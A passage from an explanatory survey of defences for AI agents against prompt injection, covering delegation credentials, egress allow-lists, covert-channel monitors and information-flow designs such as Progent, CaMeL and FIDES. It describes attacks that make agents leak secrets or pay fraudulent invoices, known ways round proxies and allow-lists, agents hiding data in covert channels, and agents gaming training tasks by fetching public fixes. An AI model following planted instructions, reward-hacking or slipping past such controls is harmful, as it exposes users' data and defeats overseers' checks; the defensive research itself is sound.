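An ordinary credential works for a set period, so it can remain valid after a two-minute job ends or expire halfway through a long one. Surapani and colleagues discuss credentials tied to a particular task, with limits on the number of uses or the recipient. A macaroon, a type of token from 2014, suits this because each holder can add restrictions before passing it on.

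This limits what a thief or a forgotten worker can do with an old credential. It does much less to stop B from paying the fraudulent invoice, since the payment takes only a moment.

The payment service could check the request better if it had a record of how the request reached it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires every agent's authority to be cryptographically traceable to a human grant. With such a record, the service could refuse to pay because the chain began with permission to read. Investigators could also use the record to find where the chain went wrong.

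Most existing systems rely on OAuth 2.0, the standard for giving one application limited access to another on a user's behalf. An OAuth token carries scopes, such as permission to read files, and specifies its lifetime and the service it is meant for. An extension called token exchange lets a service trade one token for another when it needs to call the next service. The new token can identify both the user and the agent acting for them. It can also list earlier agents, but under the standard, services aren't supposed to base access decisions on that list. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), notes that the standard also doesn't define how to preserve and validate the delegation path, and proposes six ways to do so.

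Even a perfect record of the path would not include what the user wanted. A scope for reading files doesn't specify which files the task concerns, who may receive their contents or when the task is over. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can include details of a specific transaction. But a person or a model must first translate a request like "sort out these invoices" into those details, and Surapani and colleagues consider this translation the unsolved part of the problem.

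A company can avoid some of the translation by deciding in advance which agents may delegate to which. OWASP recommends blocking the transfer of privileges between agents except through predefined workflows. Agent A might be allowed to call a search agent but not the finance agent. The harness can enforce this without interpreting the wording of any request. But if summarizing invoices sometimes leads to paying them, the company will want to let Agent A call the finance agent, and a planted request could then trigger the same call.

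### Comparing the tool with the task

El Helou, Ryder and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*, try to supply the missing intent. Their system, developed at Cisco, sits between the agent's software, the model and the tools. It first makes five fixed checks:

- the tool descriptions match the ones the system first recorded;
- the model really did request a tool call;
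- the call goes to the tool that the model named;
- the arguments are the ones that the model wrote;
- the result reaches the model unaltered.

These five checks catch tampering by the software around the model. If someone tricks the model itself into requesting a transfer, all five pass, because the model did make the request.

The system therefore also checks whether a requested tool fits the user's task. One model call briefly summarizes the task from the conversation. Another uses that summary and the tool's name and description to decide whether the tool fits. The authorization server, which issues permissions, can then grant only what the task appears to need.

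El Helou and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. The simplest set has 935 task-tool pairs, some matched and some mismatched. Another has 1,870 simulated conversations, in which copies of the same model played the user and the assistant. In the mismatched cases, the assistant had hidden instructions to work towards an irrelevant tool while appearing helpful. The table compares the simple pairs with the multi-turn conversations from the second set, which were the hardest cases.

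| Model doing the check | Pairs: wrong tool allowed | Pairs: right tool blocked | Conversations: wrong tool allowed | Conversations: right tool blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 2% | 13% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 0% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 2% | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

It matters both when a checker blocks tools a task needs and when it allows irrelevant ones. If a task needed ten tools and the errors were independent, a checker that wrongly blocked 7% of needed tools would allow all ten only about 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). Opus 4.6 would allow all ten about 82% of the time, but it also allowed a fifth of the irrelevant tools. Newer models may make fewer errors of both kinds.

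The check on meaning uses the tool's name and description but not the arguments of the call, so it would approve the email tool for an assistant whose task includes sending email, even if the message was going to a stranger. Each test conversation also contains only one tool call, so the results give little evidence about chains of calls, where a tool that looks irrelevant may be a necessary first step. El Helou and colleagues conclude that such checks aren't yet enough on their own for long, high-stakes tasks.

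The check would probably catch the invoice fraud if it compared the payment tool with the user's request for a summary. But the system allows the requester to be another agent. If the check took B's task from A's message, the payment tool would match the request, and the check would miss the fraud. The comparison helps only if the agents pass along the user's original words.

### Does narrow delegation defeat the purpose?

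People use agents largely because they can't predict every step of a job. If a company has to specify each tool, destination and route beforehand, it could write an ordinary program instead. Surapani and colleagues note that developers who value this flexibility are tempted to give agents broad access at the start.

The DelegateGuard tests give this objection some support. The agents finished all the harmless tasks, but each of the five workflows had only one legitimate destination, which the experimenters knew in advance. When they left one necessary operation out of the first grant, the monitor blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. With an open-ended job, there would be many more chances to leave something out.

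Surapani and colleagues suggest stricter controls for riskier actions. Agents would have narrow credentials for low-risk reading, and the harness would log what they did. A server would check riskier operations against both the agent's and the user's permissions. A person would have to approve each payment, deletion, outside message or change to permissions.

This answers much of the objection, because an agent probably needs most of its freedom while it is searching and planning, when mistakes usually do little harm. It works less well when reading is sensitive. An assistant that combines someone's calendar, location and email can work out things it couldn't learn from any one of them. Frequent requests for approval also wear people down until they grant a broad permission to stop being asked. Nobody can yet say how strict the controls should be, since the field has no agreed way to measure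 wrongly blocked actions and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented. For the office assistant, a sensible start would be to let it consult any agent that only reads non-sensitive records, and to have an employee approve each payment that the refund agent proposes.

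## What does an egress allow-list stop, and what does it miss?

In DelegateGuard's scripted tests, a fixed list of permitted destinations prevented most leaks, although it didn't depend on what the agents were trying to do. An egress allow-list applies the same idea to all of an agent's network traffic. If planted text leads the office assistant to try to send customer records to a stranger's server, the connection fails because the server isn't on the list, even if nobody has recognized the planted text.

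Software outside the model has to enforce the list. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tried writing it into the model's standing instructions instead. They built a chatbot that answers questions about concerts, gave it one tool for fetching web addresses, and told it to refuse any address outside a short list. With all seven models they tested, this stopped every attempt made through the chat to get a forbidden address fetched. But when they planted text in a concert review, Llama 3.3 70B fetched the forbidden address in all ten trials, while the other six models never did. Without the list, Llama had fetched it in six trials, though the planted text was different. Ten trials in a single conversation is a small sample, but the protection clearly depended on the model.

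### The path of one request

Suppose the office assistant needs to read a courier's tracking page. The model writes a tool call, and the harness runs the fetching tool inside a sandbox that can reach the internet only through a proxy, a separate program that forwards requests and returns the replies. The proxy checks the request against its list of rules and opens the connection if a rule allows the courier's site. It refuses any request that matches no rule, so destinations that nobody thought about are blocked by default.

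Blocking direct connections matters as much as the list, because programs usually find a proxy through a setting they can ignore. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the Linux sandbox runs each command in its own network space with no direct outside connection, so a program that ignores the proxy reaches nothing. However, Anthropic warns that most database drivers can't connect from inside the sandbox, even when the database's host is on the list.

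*Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in restricted environments, tests the restrictions before the agent starts. Three sets of probes confirm that forbidden operations fail, that attempts to get around the restrictions fail, and that permitted operations still work. In 2026, laboratories disclosed cases of agents reaching external systems during tests, so checking the boundary in advance seems worth the few seconds it takes.

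### What the proxy must be able to read

A rule can refer to a network address, a host name, or one kind of request to one part of a site. The more precise the rule, the more of the traffic the filter has to read.

| Rule on | What the filter must read | What it can't tell apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network address | The numeric destination of the traffic | Different sites that share an address |
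| Host name | The name of the site that the program asks for | Different pages, accounts and actions on that site |
| Path and method | The decrypted request | Two permitted requests that carry different data |

Rules that list IP addresses are the simplest, but they go out of date when outside services change their addresses. A rule that lets the assistant reach the courier today might block that connection next week. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container system Kubernetes, calls for host names instead for this reason.

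If the allow-list uses host names, the proxy can leave the traffic encrypted. It can then detect that the assistant is contacting the courier, but not which page it requests or what it sends. The same entry can also allow different destinations in different products. According to GitHub, an entry for a domain in Copilot also allows all its subdomains. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, an exact host name matches only itself, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An administrator who copied a list from Codex to Copilot would therefore allow more destinations than intended.

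Rules on paths and methods are stricter. The path identifies part of a site, and the method specifies the operation, such as GET for reading data or POST for sending it. Both are inside the encrypted request, so the proxy has to decrypt the request, check it, and encrypt it again before sending it on. For this to work, programs in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can then read any passwords they send. The proxy can't apply these rules to traffic it can't decrypt. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes a read-only mode in Codex that turns off one type of tunnel completely, because the proxy can't check whether the traffic inside it only reads data.

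An agent restricted to reading methods such as GET can still leak data and change records. The address in a GET request can contain data, and some servers change things in response to a GET. The concert chatbot's only tool sent GET requests, yet in the version without a list, five of the seven models used it to delete a record in all ten trials. Blocking the other methods prevents ordinary uploads, so it is still worth doing where the agent only needs to download.

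### A policy in practice

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues at General Reasoning (2026) describe an egress policy that combines all these elements. They trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. Many of the tasks were bugs from real open-source projects whose fixes were already public. In one audit, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest.

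This was cheating rather than data theft, but it poses the same problem for a filter. The tasks needed network access to download software, so it couldn't always be cut off completely, and the agents could use the same access to cheat.

Each sandbox therefore has its own policy. It starts with an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method. Ready-made groups of rules for common software registries follow, and a final rule denies everything else. The proxy decrypts every request and checks it against the policy. When it refuses one, it returns an error with the reason, so the program stops instead of waiting for a reply. A trial mode logs what the policy would have blocked without blocking it, which helps an administrator find out what a task needs before enforcing the rules.

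The order of the rules matters because a rule that allows a whole site can also allow something on it that should be blocked. The public package registry for the Go programming language, for example, also serves later versions of the project that an agent is supposed to repair, with the fix included. Zarov and colleagues put rules that deny the project and its copies ahead of the group that allows the registry. A list of host names couldn't make this exception, because the registry uses one host name for everything.

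The policy can also change during a task. Setup often needs to download a lot, so it can run with wider access. The environment then switches to the agent's narrower policy before the agent runs its first command. At the switch, the proxy closes every connection that setup opened, because the agent might otherwise keep using one that the new policy forbids.

The agents have administrator rights inside the sandbox and can rewrite almost any file there, so Zarov and colleagues keep the rules outside it, in the proxy and in a separate network policy. They don't measure how much cheating this design prevented. Their earlier fixes give some reason for caution, because closing one route often sent the agents to another. For example, the agents turned to GitHub after their trainers removed the answers from the project history stored in the sandbox.

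### Silent Egress: measuring what leaves

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted text makes an agent send data out, and how well an allow-list prevents it. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and automatically loaded a preview of any web address in the user's message. The user always asked for a summary of a page, which contained planted instructions to send a secret from the agent's context to a server the experimenters controlled.

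The tests varied where the instructions appeared on the page, whether the link led there directly or through redirects, and whether the agent was to send the secret whole or in parts. This gave 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 set-ups, each run 30 times. The agent sent data out in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%).

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer was a harmless-looking summary that gave the user no sign that anything else had happened. A safety check on the agent's text would have passed nearly all these runs, because the leak was in a tool call. Lan and colleagues therefore measured leaks by counting the requests that arrived at their server.

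In 120 trials with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server, which confirms that the planted text caused the leaks. A company monitoring traffic could still get false alarms, since an office assistant contacts many unfamiliar sites for good reasons.

For one of the 16 set-ups, they compared defences over 30 runs each. Some of the results were:

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data left |
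| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to treat web content as data | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags around untrusted text | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allow-list | 100% | 0% |

The zero for the allow-list was almost guaranteed, because the experimenters chose a destination that was clearly not on it. The 100% beside it is more informative. The agent tried to send the secret every time, so the list did nothing to stop the planted text from taking control of it. The list wouldn't have helped if a permitted destination had suited the attacker.

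Lan and colleagues also tested two filters that look for secrets in outgoing requests. Neither let any data out, but the results are hard to interpret. The agent attempted to send data in only 23.3% of runs with one filter and in none with the other, yet the filters act after the model has written its request, so they shouldn't change what it attempts.

The figures for attacks that sent the secret in parts have a similar problem. These attacks succeeded in about 77% of runs, against 99% for attacks that sent it whole. Lan and colleagues report that the share of runs exposing sensitive data in the first request fell by 73%, from 96.7% to 26.3%. But their figure for the first three requests is lower, at 15.8%, which is impossible under their own definition. Whatever the exact number, a scanner that looks at each request alone can miss a secret that leaves in pieces, while an allow-list blocks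 all the pieces if their destination isn't on it.

The 88.1% figure is a poor guide to current agents because the model was small, its instructions were minimal, and the secret was already in its context. Lan and colleagues suggest that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the injection tests on 2026 models suggest the opposite. The comparison between controls should stay valid for longer, since a network block works the same way whichever model the agent uses.

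### Leaks through allowed destinations

An allow-list approves a destination as a whole, even when it is a large service with many users. If a company allows github.com so that its agent can download code, the agent can also reach pages where outsiders post and read. Docker, whose sandboxes filter traffic by domain, warns that agents could use such pages to leak data. Broad entries like this are common. The optional list of common dependencies in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* includes github.com, google.com, azure.com and microsoft.com. The fixed list in *Permission Denied* has 205 domains, and an administrator would struggle to say what an outsider could do with each of them.

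EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how data can leave through a service that an allow-list permits. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that one email from an outsider could make the assistant leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft's interface limited which sites a page could contact, but the policy allowed a Microsoft Teams service through which data could leave. A reviewer would have had little reason to question an entry that belonged to Microsoft. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

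Allowed domains can also change hands. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce. One domain on the platform's trusted list had expired, and Noma's researchers bought it. The domain had presumably been safe when it was added to the list. Salesforce has since secured it and tightened its controls. A company can reduce this risk by regularly removing unused entries and checking who owns the rest.

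Lan and colleagues point out that an attacker may break into a site on the list, or an allowed site may redirect visitors elsewhere. A proxy can handle redirects by checking each destination against the list. It can do much less about a compromised site, because the site's domain name is still on the list.

Claude Code's proxy normally uses the host name a program supplies to decide whether to allow a connection, without reading the encrypted traffic. That name may be misleading, and Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox might exploit this to reach a host outside the list. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes SplitBench, a test environment for coding agents whose proxy also rejects a connection if the server name in the encrypted handshake differs from the allowed one, or if the allowed name leads to an internal address. Even so, the proxy can't inspect what a connection carries,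 so allowing a domain still gives access to the whole service.

An allow-list enforced by a web proxy may also miss name lookups, which turn a host name into a numeric address by sending a message to another computer. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* deliberately leaves its lookup service open because programs need it to find permitted hosts. Lan and colleagues didn't test whether data could leave through these lookups. In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, programs can't make lookups directly, which avoids the problem for the commands the sandbox covers.

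The answer to a DNS lookup can also change between the proxy's check and the connection. Codex blocks hostnames that resolve to private addresses, but OpenAI calls this a best-effort check that reduces the risk without eliminating it. OpenAI recommends additional controls lower in the network for companies that expect attackers to manipulate DNS lookups.

Few allow-lists can be empty, because most agents need to reach the service that hosts their model. That service may also offer file storage and web search. SplitBench narrows this entry by sending model requests through a separate relay that forwards nothing else by default. The relay also adds the account credentials, so the agent never holds a key that it could use elsewhere.

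### Recipients as well as hosts

A list of allowed hosts gives almost no protection against a misdirected email. The harness sends all of the office assistant's messages through the company's own mail server, so a leak to a stranger uses the same host as a reply to a customer. Sharing a document with an outsider has the same problem, because it involves contacting only the storage service the company already uses.

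These tools need a list of permitted recipients, which the harness compares with the arguments of each call. For email, the harness should check everyone who will receive a copy. For a document, it should check every person and group that will be able to open it, and treat a public link as a recipient.

A short list works well for an agent that only writes internal reports, since the list can include only the company's own staff. Customer service is harder because, if the list includes every customer, the assistant can send one customer's records to another without breaking any rule.

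The harness could fill in the recipient itself. The office assistant could supply an order number, and the harness would look up the email address on that order, so a stranger's address in a complaint would never reach the email tool. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend something similar for web requests, where the model names a concert and the application works out which web address to contact.

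Planted text might still lead the assistant to choose the wrong order or put somebody else's details in the message. Preventing that requires rules that set the permitted recipients based on the task and track which data goes to whom. Lists of allowed hosts and recipients also don't prevent harm inside the company's systems, such as issuing a refund nobody is owed or deleting an archive the agent should have kept.

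### Data hidden in ordinary messages

Many companies scan outgoing messages for leaks. An ordinary scanner looks for data it can recognize, such as passwords or customer numbers. It will miss data that an agent has hidden in a normal-looking message, for instance in invisible characters or in the choice between two synonyms. Security researchers call this a covert channel. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) presents a monitor for such channels.

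Metere assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send, and that the message is going to an allowed destination. The monitor's aim is to limit how much hidden data can get through. Outgoing text passes through ten stages with three kinds of job:

- Detection stages look for credentials, values that the system has marked as sensitive, repeated messages and unusually random text.
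- Rewriting stages remove invisible characters, replace lookalike letters, and standardize spacing and wording, so that these no longer carry information.
- The remaining stages limit how much the agent sends and control the timing.

The monitor also gives each destination an allowance of hidden bits, which refills at a steady rate. It estimates how many hidden bits each message could carry and deducts them from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. An ordinary scanner has no comparable limit, so an agent could keep sending hidden data in amounts too small to trigger it.

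To test the monitor, Metere wrote programs that hide random bits in messages and others that try to recover them after the monitor has done its work. If X is a hidden bit and Y is the recovered bit, the remaining capacity of the channel is their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over all combinations of hidden and recovered values. For random bits, the result is 1 if the receiver recovers every bit and 0 if the received message reveals nothing about them. This is more useful than counting the messages the monitor flags, because it measures what the receiver can still learn.

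When all stages enforced their rules, the capacity of every text channel in the test fell to zero. With the default settings, capacity fell by an average of 60.2%. The published results show five channels completely closed and four completely open. Those nine average about 56%, while Metere's 60.2% covers eleven. By default, the monitor enforces only changes that shouldn't damage legitimate messages, and otherwise logs what it finds. It flagged every message on the four open channels but let the data through.

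These results come from one author at a vendor, who wrote both the attacks and the defence. Each text channel had 20 trials, and programs hid the data, so the tests don't show how often or how well a real agent would hide it. Some leakage is also unavoidable because, as Metere notes, an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

The stronger settings have drawbacks. Sending messages at a constant rate closes the timing channel but delays them. An optional stage uses a second language model to rephrase each message, which adds expense and creates another model that planted text could influence. If that model is unavailable, the message goes out without rephrasing, so this stage doesn't fail closed.

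Images and sound need different treatment, because no filter can reliably distinguish real music from data encoded as tones. The monitor lets media through unchanged if it carries a valid signature from an approved source, and slightly alters everything else. Some information can survive the alteration. For example, an agent could use the overall brightness of an image as a signal. The monitor can limit that signal to three bits per image by default, but can't remove it without ruining the picture.

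For the office assistant, removing invisible characters is probably worthwhile from the start, since readers lose nothing. The rest of the monitor makes more sense for a company that has already dealt with simpler leaks. A customer's home address in plain English would probably pass through all ten stages unless something had marked it as sensitive.

### Network defaults in three coding agents

Coding agents have the best-documented network controls, and their makers have chosen quite different starting points:

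| Agent | Default in 2026 | Limits that the maker states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex (June) | Commands have no network access | The check on name lookups is best effort |
| Copilot cloud agent (August) | Firewall on, with a recommended allow-list | Covers only processes that the agent starts through its command tool; sophisticated attacks may bypass it |
| Claude Code (October) | Sandbox off; once on, its list of domains starts empty | Covers only shell commands; doesn't inspect encrypted traffic |

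Codex has the strictest default. Its cloud version has full internet access during setup, then goes offline and removes any stored secrets before the agent starts. On a user's own machine, network access and the domain list have separate switches. If a user turns on the network but leaves the proxy off, commands can reach any destination. Codex's web search is separate from both, and normally uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages.

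Copilot's default is more convenient because its recommended list already includes the usual sources of software. By default, each repository's administrators can change the settings. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced controls that let an organization set one policy for all its repositories and stop them from adding their own entries. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot warns the developer and shows the address and the command that made the request. This warning could be valuable because a blocked request may be the only visible sign that an agent is following planted instructions.

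Claude Code's sandbox is optional. When it is on, the agent's commands can reach a new domain only if the user or, in one mode, a second model approves. Administrators can instead block every domain outside a fixed list. But if the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. The agent can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Anthropic provides settings that prevent both, and a company that relies on the sandbox for security should use them.

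Neither the Copilot firewall nor the Claude Code sandbox covers tools that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, and Claude Code's built-in web tools also follow separate rules. An office assistant built this way might well use the protocol to reach its email and customer database, so its most sensitive calls would bypass the filter.

Anthropic's answer is to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, so that one boundary surrounds the agent and the tools on the same machine. Tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as hosted web search, are still outside that boundary because their traffic never passes through the company's proxy. SplitBench handles these tools at the relay, which blocks the agent from using them by default.

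## Can rules about data flow catch harmful chains?

An email allow-list can confirm that a message is going to a customer, but not that the order details in it belong to that customer. Data-flow rules can check this. When a tool returns data, the harness labels it with where it came from and who may see it, carries the labels through every later step, and checks them in ordinary code before running a call. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) presents this as an extension of information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s.

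### Labelling the office assistant's data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, and the integrity label records whether an outsider could have written it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both:

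{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

Likewise, a summary of a trusted document and an untrusted one is untrusted.

Two rules then apply to tool calls. An action with real consequences may run only if everything that influenced it is trusted, and the agent may send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

Suppose the office assistant looks up a customer's record, which the harness labels private, so that only staff and that customer may read it. The assistant then opens a web page, which the harness labels untrusted. Someone has planted instructions on the page to email the record to an address that appears only there, and the model writes the email. The first rule blocks the call because the address is untrusted. The second blocks it because the address's owner isn't allowed to read the record.

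Neither rule depends on the wording of the page or the email. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a checker of this type that can catch a leak even when the agent has paraphrased the data, because the checker tracks which records the agent used.

The hard part is knowing whether the address came from the web page, since one model reads everything. The safe assumption is that everything it has read influenced the whole call. Under that assumption, once the assistant has opened the courier's tracking page, the first rule would block even an apology to the customer. Costa and colleagues measured this effect by adding such rules to an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o. With no attack under way, its completion rate for tasks in the messaging service Slack fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

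### Checking the call outside the model

A policy enforcement point is the part of the harness that intercepts each call and applies the rules. The "intent gate" in ASI02 is one. It treats whatever the model writes as an untrusted request, so even an attacker who completely fools the model can only make a request. The code then checks the request against the rules and runs or refuses it.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* reports that FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, leaves enforcement to the language model. That seems wrong, because in their published algorithm the surrounding program checks the policy before each call and the model has no part in the decision.

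An enforcement point covers only the calls that pass through it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can run as a proxy that needs no changes to the agent, but the proxy doesn't cover tools built into the agent. A second version, which developers add to the agent's code, does cover them.

### Progent, CaMeL and FIDES

Three designs from 2025 have shaped most of the later work. All three have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data.

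**Progent** uses a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, rather than labels on data. It blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For the office assistant, the rules might at first allow it only to look up one order. Once it has found the customer's address, a new rule could allow email to that address alone.

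The danger is that planted text could influence the model that updates the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection. The current version of Progent has an answer. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the harness applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks this condition. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval.

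On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well the model wrote the rules, not the guarantee about expansions. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed a review.

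CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything from outside. One model takes the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values such as a date or a name. An interpreter runs the program, tracks what each value depends on, and checks the data rules before each call. CaMeL builds on a two-model design proposed by Willison, who welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) as a break from two and a half years of very little progress.

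For the lost parcel, the program might look up the order, ask the second model whether the tracking page shows a loss, issue a refund if it does, and email the address on the order. Planted text could produce a false "yes", but it couldn't add a step that emails a stranger.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran the banking tasks with the data rules on and off. With the rules off, CaMeL completed about 67% to 71% of the tasks, depending on the model, and 5 of 622 finished attack runs succeeded. With the rules on, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the tasks. Most of the protection in this benchmark therefore came from fixing the plan in advance, while the data rules stopped the few remaining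 attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

CaMeL's guarantee also applied only to a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include one of CaMeL's designers, shows that the guarantee can fail when one CaMeL agent delegates to another. The first agent's planner never sees the untrusted text, but its program can include that text in a request to the second agent, which treats the request as its user's instruction. This is how the finance agent in the earlier example came to pay a stranger's invoice. The paper's revised design, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL,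 though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

**FIDES**, from Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which the agent chooses its next step after each result. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than anything already in the model's context, the harness stores the data and shows the model only a name for it. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. If it needs information from the contents, it can query a second model that has no tools.

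With its rules on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. The benchmark counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was real. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four task types, compared with about 42% for a basic agent under the same kind of rules. This is the 8% improvement they report. A basic agent with no rules averaged 84%. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with rules grew to 16 points.

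| | Progent | CaMeL | FIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the rules apply to | Tools and their arguments | A fixed program and the values in it | Labels on everything the agent reads and writes |
| When the agent can change its plan | At any time, within the rules | Never | At any time, within the rules |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 1.0% (Shi and colleagues) | 0% (*SecureClaw*) | 0% (Costa and colleagues) |
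| AgentDojo tasks completed with no attack | 61% (*SecureClaw*) | 30% (*SecureClaw*) | 50% (Costa and colleagues) |

The models and set-ups differ, so small gaps between these figures mean little. *SecureClaw* also reports at least 20 successful attacks on Progent in 629 attempts, or about 3%, compared with 1.0% in Progent's own tests.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works when somebody can write it in advance. But if a user asks the assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the right steps depend on the messages. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, so a defence can score well on that benchmark by sticking to its first plan and ignoring everything the agent reads later.

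Their own benchmark has 60 shopping, coding and everyday tasks, all of which require the agent to change its plan. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of four models. Its attack success rate was zero, but an agent that took no actions would also score zero. Progent completed between 3% and 25% of the tasks, while undefended agents completed 10% to 60%. Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and the errors accumulated over long tasks until it blocked nearly everything useful.

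AgentDyn is a harsh test of these designs. Real work presumably mixes predictable and unpredictable tasks, and a company could use CaMeL for the predictable ones. The experimenters also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which kept the tests running but removed the obvious remedy when a rule blocks a legitimate step.

Costa and colleagues offer a partial answer in FIDES, which can limit the second model's reply to a yes or no, or to a choice from a short list. The agent might ask whether an email contains a meeting request and create a calendar entry if the answer is yes. The email can then influence what the agent does, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. They left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few tasks needed it, so its value on tasks like AgentDyn's is still unmeasured.

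Later designs try to let the agent continue after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) argues that agents get stuck when labels can only become stricter, and replaces the usual abort with recovery steps that the policy permits. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), Prudentia considers the rules from the start of planning and separates permission to trust data from approval to perform an action. An employee could then approve one payment based on an untrusted invoice without marking the whole invoice as trusted.

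### Environment Steering

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports the best combination of safety and usefulness on AgentDyn so far. Its system represents the harness as a database in which each tool has one table for its arguments and another for its results. When the model requests a call, the harness treats the arguments as a proposed new row and checks where they came from before the tool runs. For a request to buy a shirt again, a rule might require the product number to match a shirt in the user's order history.

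Each task has its own rules, written mostly by a language model. In the shopping tasks, one model call extracts facts from the user's request, such as a recipient or a product, and puts them in a table of trusted facts. Claude Opus 4.8 then receives the request, the tool descriptions, the tables and some worked examples, and writes the rules and a message that the agent sees if it breaks one. To produce the examples, Summers and colleagues generated rules for ten tasks, corrected them by hand, and picked a varied sample. They also describe checking generated rules against the task and the benchmark's requirements.

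For a request to buy a smart watch, the model wrote six rules. Five of them ban web browsing, web forms, email, money transfers and password changes during the task. The sixth allows a product into the cart only if it appears in search results about smart watches. The ban on browsing is odd, because the model was told to write no rule about web visits when the user hasn't named a site. The ban does no harm if the shop's own search tool is enough, but it shows that a generated rule can be stricter than anyone intended.

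According to the instructions, if the user's request names a destination, it is enough to require that the message go there, without checking its content. The argument is that data can't reach an attacker if it can go only where the user asked, whatever the message contains. Scanning the content too would add little protection and would sometimes block a message that properly includes private data.

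A request may not name a destination because the agent has to look it up, as when the user asks it to pay a bill and the account number is on the bill. The rule then requires the number to appear in a page that the agent fetched, and a language model checks whether someone planted it there. If the request names no destination and the task doesn't require sending money or email to anyone, the rule blocks the tool completely.

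This argument is sound for theft by an outsider if the rule covers every recipient. The rule covers only the main recipient of an email, because the system can't yet handle lists of copied recipients. The argument also doesn't cover sending the right customer someone else's order. Summers and colleagues do have rules for a similar case, which let the agent's answer include private details only about the patient the user named.

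They tested the system on four benchmarks, averaging over four or five models:

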